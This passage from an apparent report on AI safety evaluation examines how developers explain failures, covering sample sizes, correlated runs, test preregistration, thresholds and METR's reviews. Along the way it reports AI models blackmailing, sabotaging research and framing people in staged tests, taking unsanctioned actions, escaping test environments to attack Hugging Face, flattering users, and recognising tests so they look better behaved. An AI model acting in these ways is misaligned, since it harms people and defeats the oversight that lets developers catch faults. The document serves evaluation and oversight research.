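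A more serious objection is that normalization means repeatedly accepting the same known departure, and for most of the AI cases the public record contains one episode. A single bad decision could equally come from haste, ignorance or a badly written rule. Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish between records that merely fit the pattern a theory describes, records that the theory explains at least as well as its rivals do, and records with evidence that rules the rivals out. Most of the evidence about AI laboratories only fits the pattern.

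OpenAI's summer of 2026 comes closest to a series, because staff saw signs of trouble in late May, June and early July, and testing continued or resumed each time. But the people leading the July response did not know what others had found, so they could not have grown used to the danger. The episode is therefore better evidence of blocked information than of normalization.

An investigator would need three things to show normalization: a dated list of every time the same problem appeared, the safety limit in force each time, and what the people who approved continuing had been told. The Challenger commission could assemble this record for the O-rings, flight by flight, and see the acceptable depth of erosion change, but outsiders have no comparable record for an AI laboratory.

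Barkett and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One is their test of whether laboratories change their safety rules after incidents or after competitors' moves. The other is to compare the accounts of safety researchers who have left, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. Both would help, but a rival's new model is both a competitive threat and new information about what AI can do, so the timing of a looser rule often won't show which of these led to the change. Former employees may have left because they were unusually worried, and those who stayed may have reasons to be less candid.

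AI companies have also shown some evidence of learning. Anthropic publicly withdrew its explanation of its models' intrusions after its own experiments contradicted it. OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false, though this rule will be stronger evidence once staff have had to stop something expensive because of it. AI companies also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

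### When the public overreacts

While the concern so far has been that organizations excuse AI failures too easily, the public may judge them too harshly. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing between it and a human forecaster. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Chiara Longoni and colleagues reported in 2023 that people also generalize more from one AI system's failure to other AI systems than from one person's failure to other people.

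If people react this way, a company that discounts a failure may be correcting their error. Waymo has the strongest case for this, because human drivers passed the same school buses and injure far more people per mile. Someone who gave up robotaxis for a human driver after watching the Atlanta video would probably be less safe.

The argument has limits. Generalizing from one machine to another is sensible when both run the same software, as with the three Waymos in one freeway closure. It is a mistake mainly when people treat different systems as one, as in blaming Waymo for Cruise's crash. Dietvorst's participants could also see how well the human had done, whereas Tesla's customers mostly could not make that comparison fairly because the company's published figures compared different kinds of crashes.

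People don't always punish machines, either. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), a marketing study, predicted that consumers would respond less negatively to a brand after an algorithm's error than after a human one. This need not contradict Dietvorst, because someone can stop trusting a tool and still excuse the company that used it. The eight cases also include plenty of public loyalty. ChatGPT users demanded the return of GPT-4o, and Britain ordered more Altius drones after Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using them. A company that believes its critics are overreacting therefore has to show this with a fair comparison.

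### Why Cruise stopped and others kept going

The quality of the organizations' explanations does not account for which ones kept operating. Cruise estimated that its crash was a rare event, and nobody has refuted that estimate. Tesla's and Waymo's remedies demonstrably failed to end the problems they addressed. Yet Cruise lost its driverless permits, while Tesla and Waymo have expanded.

The most obvious difference between Cruise and Tesla is that Cruise needed a permit. The California DMV could stop Cruise's driverless cars in a day, while NHTSA mostly investigates cars that people already own. No comparable body licensed chatbots or leaderboard scores. The permit also helps explain why withholding information hurt Cruise so much. Meta advertised a score that its released model had not earned, and the Navy publicized a successful demonstration but not a collision. Neither had to persuade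 a licensing authority that it could be trusted.

Waymo is a closer comparison because the same DMV acted against it in November 2026, but barred its cars only from freeways. Waymo had filed recalls and published crash data that others could check, which gave the DMV some basis for separating the dangerous part of the service from the rest. The companies differed in more than openness, since Waymo reported no injuries from the freeway incidents and by June had driven more than 50 times as far without a human driver as Cruise had when it called its crash an edge case.

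Independent records also meant that neither Waymo nor OpenAI could have kept its failure quiet for long. The Austin school district kept its own count of the buses Waymo's cars passed, and Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own agents. After the Cruise crash, regulators depended heavily on the company's video and its employees' account of it. Once they learned what the account had omitted, they had reason to doubt everything else Cruise had told them.

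How long each company could wait depended on its owner's funding. GM gave up on Cruise after little more than a year without driverless passenger service, while Alphabet kept paying for Waymo's expansion. Because only one company closed, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed, and GM might still have given up on Cruise if Cruise had been more candid. The closure also ended any chance of checking Cruise's estimate on the road, which would have taken tens of millions of driverless miles.

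## What this means for safety evaluations

Checking Cruise's estimate on the road would have been slow and dangerous. Developers can check most claims about an AI model much faster and more safely, because they can run thousands of copies at once in a properly sealed environment. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can or will do something dangerous. Evaluators can also use one to check the explanation a developer gives after a failure, if they decide beforehand what they will count.

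### How many clean runs are enough

A developer that calls a failure an edge case is claiming that it rarely happens. To check this, evaluators have to describe the situations the claim covers, sample from them, and count failures across trials.

If a model has a probability *p* of failing in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Evaluators who want 95 per cent confidence rule out any failure rate that would produce that result less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 100 clean runs, evaluators can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 per cent. Showing that a remedy has brought the rate below 0.5 per cent takes about 600 clean runs.

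It takes far fewer runs to show that a remedy had some effect. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats. If an update had changed nothing, the chance of 13 clean runs in a row would be slightly under 5 per cent. That result would be decent evidence that the update had helped, but the failure rate could still be as high as 20 per cent.

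Good models often fail an evaluation that requires a perfect score. The table gives the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 0.5 per cent, depending on how many failures the evaluators allow. The last column is for a model that easily meets the standard, with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that the good model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
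| 1 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% |

Evaluators have to choose a row before they start. If they instead start with 598 runs, extend the test to 947 if they see a failure, and extend it to 1,258 if they see a second, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent would pass about 9 per cent of the time instead of 5.

The choice of test situations matters as much as their number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of an agent's tasks are impossible, and that the agent breaks its rules in 10 per cent of those and in 0.01 per cent of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 0.2 per cent, so evaluators who test 600 tasks chosen at random have a 28 per cent chance of finding no failures. If they test 600 impossible tasks instead, they will see about 60. The developer can still argue that impossible tasks are an edge case, but it then has to defend the 2 per cent estimate, which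 can be checked against its own logs.

However, counting failures works less well when they are rare. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million runs takes three million runs without a failure, and even then the model could still fail a thousand times in a billion tasks.

### When the runs resemble one another

The 3/*n* rule assumes that runs fail independently. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes how aircraft engine failures can be linked. Birds flock, so a plane that has a bird in one engine is more likely to have one in the other. A second engine therefore protects against a total loss of power less than it would if the engines failed independently.

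AI evaluations have the same problem when evaluators write 20 situations and run each 30 times. If the model always behaves the same way in a given situation, the 600 runs contain no more information than 20. Usually they are equivalent to somewhere between 20 and 600 independent runs. Statisticians often approximate this number as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per situation, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs in the same situation. The correlation is 0 if runs in the same situation are no more alike than runs in different situations, and 1 if they always have the same outcome.

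| Correlation within a situation | Equivalent independent runs | Failure rate that 600 clean runs rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | Above 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 154 | Above 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 62 | Above 4.7% |
| 1 | 20 | Above 14% |

Evaluators can't estimate the correlation between runs from a test with no failures, because 600 successes look the same whether or not the runs are correlated. They have to estimate it from a version of the model that does fail, or write more situations and run each one fewer times. They also have to isolate the runs from each other so that agents can't build on what other agents left behind, as happened in the institute's tests.

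### Retesting a remedy on fresh situations

After Cruise's crash, its engineers replayed the accident with new software. A developer can likewise replay a failure with an updated AI model, but training can teach a model to pass the test it failed without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran into this when they tried to train blackmail and similar behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. They measured its average rate of misbehaviour across three staged tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first tried the obvious remedy, which was to generate thousands of similar dilemmas and train the model on the answers in which it did not misbehave.

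| Extra training | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the staged tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that resist temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also discuss the ethics | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

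The last two remedies did equally well on the staged tests but differed on a separate automated audit of other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice did best overall, although it had seen about a twenty-eighth as much data, none of which put the model itself in a dilemma. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the staged dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

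Kutasov and colleagues call the first kind of training risky because it weakens the test without making the model much safer. A developer that reported only the fall from 22 to 1 per cent would give a misleading impression, even though the figure is accurate. The audit was also an older version of Anthropic's own, so a better score on it is limited evidence of how the model would behave in situations that nobody at Anthropic has thought of.

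A good retest therefore includes the original failure, new cases of the same kind, and quite different situations in which the same fault should appear. Someone other than the people who built the fix should write the last group and keep it from them. The test also needs enough runs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 22 to 15 per cent, evaluators need about 480 independent runs of each version. To detect a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent, they need about 4,700.

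Organizations should also run each safety test on a model known to have the fault it is meant to detect. OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 were unlikely to catch GPT-4o's flattery because none of them measured it. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 53 per cent of 36 public failures of AI systems as silent, meaning that no alarm went off and someone discovered the problem later. Bajaj worked alone and took the cases from court papers, regulators' files and similar records, so the percentage may not hold more widely. Even so, testing a known faulty model takes little extra work. If the withdrawn version of GPT-4o scores well on a flattery test, a good score for its successor is no evidence that the fault has been fixed.

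### Registering tests and publishing every run

Selective testing is easiest when nobody outside the organization knows which tests took place. Medical researchers had this problem, and since 2005 the leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. AI developers could similarly record, before testing, the exact model version, the population of situations, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the grounds for discarding any runs. Afterwards they would publish the result of every run, including those they discarded.

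This would have revealed that Meta chose among 27 variants, so readers could have allowed for the gain from picking the best one. It would also stop evaluators from deciding, after seeing the results, to exclude runs in which a model wrote that it was being tested.

Publishing the plan too early could spoil the test, because a developer might train on it. The evaluators can instead give the plan to an outside body, or publish only a hash, a short code computed from the plan. When they release the plan later, anyone can check that it produces the same code.

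A developer also needs a complete list of its runs, which can be hard to compile. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company's first search for break-ins missed one. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts. In August 2026, staff noticed the transcripts only because they were gathering material for METR, an outside organization, and found the fourth incident among them.

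Some results have to stay private because publishing them could cause harm. A full transcript of a hacking test, for example, could teach people to hack. Companies also withhold results to protect commercial secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table lets readers see which conclusions depend on evidence they can't check.

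### What result would stop a launch

Organizations tend to change their standards after a bad result. The Army began counting diverted warheads as successes after the Gulf War, and Thiokol calculated a safety margin after hot gas had begun eroding the O-rings. Evaluators can guard against this by writing down, before the test, what result would stop an AI system's launch. The limit should depend on how much harm a failure would do. Bajaj suggests separate failure budgets for systems that make critical decisions, serve customers, help staff or run experiments.

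A check just before release may come too late, because staff may already be using the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did, and that Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI had never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A threshold should therefore also apply before staff use a model widely. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that regular assessments of a whole company looked more promising than checking each model at release.

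The leading laboratories have written thresholds into their safety policies and have since changed some of them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that it abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further updates to the thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new biological and chemical weapons.

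Some changes of this kind are unavoidable. Developers guessed at their early thresholds before anyone had built models that came near them. A threshold also has to change when the test it depends on stops being useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that by August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research were saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell models apart.

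Outsiders, however, can hardly tell a necessary correction from a convenient one, particularly when models are close to a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

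OpenAI's clause plainly responds to competitors, which Barkett and colleagues treat as a sign of normalization. A laboratory could use flexibility to respond to competitors or to make technical changes. It could make its reasons easier to judge by publishing, with every change, lists of the models that would have crossed the old and new thresholds. If the lists match, the change was probably technical. If the new threshold lets through a model that the old one would have stopped, the laboratory should explain what it has learned about that model's safety.

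The law does little to set the thresholds. California and New York require leading developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan.

### METR's review of "low" risk

Anthropic has published its own estimates of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", which a company merely defending its product would have been unlikely to do.

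METR has repeatedly examined the reasoning behind such ratings. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over models' ability to recognize tests, which could make them look better behaved than they are. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research.

Three METR reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept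 out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

They agreed with Anthropic's rating but rejected much of the support for it. This disagreement matters in practice, since a model that is safe because it can't do much harm may have a more capable successor that isn't safe. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, Anthropic has to repeat the assessment more often as progress speeds up, and should write down which new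 abilities would invalidate the earlier conclusion.

### Explaining another developer's failure

After Chernobyl, Western officials called the disaster a Soviet accident, implying that it had little relevance to their own reactors. AI developers can make the same argument when a rival's model misbehaves, and usually nobody asks them to support it. For each serious failure at another company, a developer's safety report should explain why the same thing would not happen in its own models and describe a test that could show otherwise.

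A failure in one leading developer's system is probably relevant to the others, mainly because they build similar systems in similar ways. In the blackmail experiment, models from five developers made threats in most runs. When Anthropic searched its own records after the attack on Hugging Face, it found that the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Another developer could report how often each occurs in its own tests, then create all three in a sealed environment and count how many agents try to get out. Claiming that its models are better aligned would not be enough, because nobody could check the claim.

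Public accounts of AI failures are currently seldom detailed enough for rival companies to explain what went wrong. Cotra, who was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about safety are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so their researchers learn about one another's methods mostly from published papers, system cards and risk reports, which rarely contain enough detail for another company to repeat the work. If companies had to explain their rivals' failures, they would all be under pressure to publish more, though the first to do so would give away more than they received.

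### What aviation has that AI lacks

Downer doubts most claims of extreme reliability, but he accepts them for airliners. American regulators expect a critical aircraft system to run for a billion hours, on average, before it fails. To demonstrate this, a single system would have to run for more than 114,000 years without a failure, or about three times as long for 95 per cent confidence by the 3/*n* rule. Testing many systems at once shortens the time, but not nearly enough. Yet the records of most modern airliners, which fly for many hours a day over many years, have confirmed the regulators' predictions.

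Downer explains this by arguing that the predictions really come from the record of earlier aircraft rather than from tests. That record is good evidence about the next aircraft because manufacturers change their designs so slowly. They introduced electronic flight controls and new composite materials only after air forces had used them for decades, although both promised large savings on fuel. Slow change also keeps old lessons useful. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that the corners of the rectangular windows had concentrated stress in the metal, a problem that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

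Concorde was the exception. Its designers changed many things about the usual airliner at once, and only 14 Concordes entered service. They made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, while Boeing 737s made about 232 million. Concorde's only fatal crash was in July 2000. Even 50,000 flights without a fatal crash would have shown only that the crash rate was below about one in 17,000.

Leading AI models are used on something like the scale of the 737, and their designs change faster than Concorde's did. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so a serious fault should show up quickly somewhere. But much of that experience goes out of date when OpenAI replaces the model. Developers could keep more of it relevant by changing one part at a time, such as the model or the software around it, and by running the same hidden tests on every version.

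Finding the cause of a failure is also harder for AI researchers than for crash investigators, because a neural network has no broken part to examine. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail and found most support for a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training had used ordinary chats, while the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act. Adding tool descriptions to the training, even for tools the model didn't need, reduced the misbehaviour substantially. AI researchers do have one advantage over crash investigators, since they can replay the same failure hundreds of times and change one detail each time.

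AI also lacks independent investigators. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate American air crashes without the manufacturer's consent, but outsiders can investigate an AI laboratory only on terms the laboratory accepts. In September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

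METR's recent reviews suggest that these ties have not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic in public. But Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whom a bank can't dismiss after a bad report.

### Reporting duties, and the cost of strict rules

Laws now require some AI developers to tell the authorities about serious incidents. Delaney and colleagues give the deadlines for the EU and California:

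| Where | Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which binds developers that have signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California | SB 53, a law on frontier AI | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |

EU developers that have not signed the code must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind it.

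These duties would not have required companies to disclose every warning in the earlier cases. They cover serious incidents, so a near miss such as OpenAI's alert in June 2026 might not have qualified. California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, and a company that never searched its records would have had nothing to report.

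Stricter rules would catch more problems, but they have drawbacks, including more false alarms. If a model must pass 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing a safe model, a safe model will fail at least one 64 per cent of the time. Evaluators can reduce false alarms by allowing a second, larger test after a narrow failure, as long as they set the rules for it in advance.

Strict rules also cause delay, more from writing the tests than from running them. If each run takes three hours and 50 can go at once, 600 runs take a day and a half. Writing hundreds of situations that differ in more than their wording takes far longer, and people have to write new ones whenever a developer trains on the old ones. Delay can cost money, and it can also reduce safety if the waiting version would fix a fault in the one people are using.

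The least visible harm of automatic penalties for admitted failures is less candid disclosure. If every admission stops a launch or brings a fine, staff have a reason to avoid looking for failures or to understate them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report disclosed alarming things it did not have to, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. The company also revealed that a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. A rule that automatically punished both admissions would probably lead to fewer of them.

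Regulators can limit this effect by penalizing concealment more heavily than failure, as American aviation regulators do. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme through which pilots and others can report near misses, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI would let an engineer report an agent that got out of its test environment and harmed nobody, while the developer could still stop the test.
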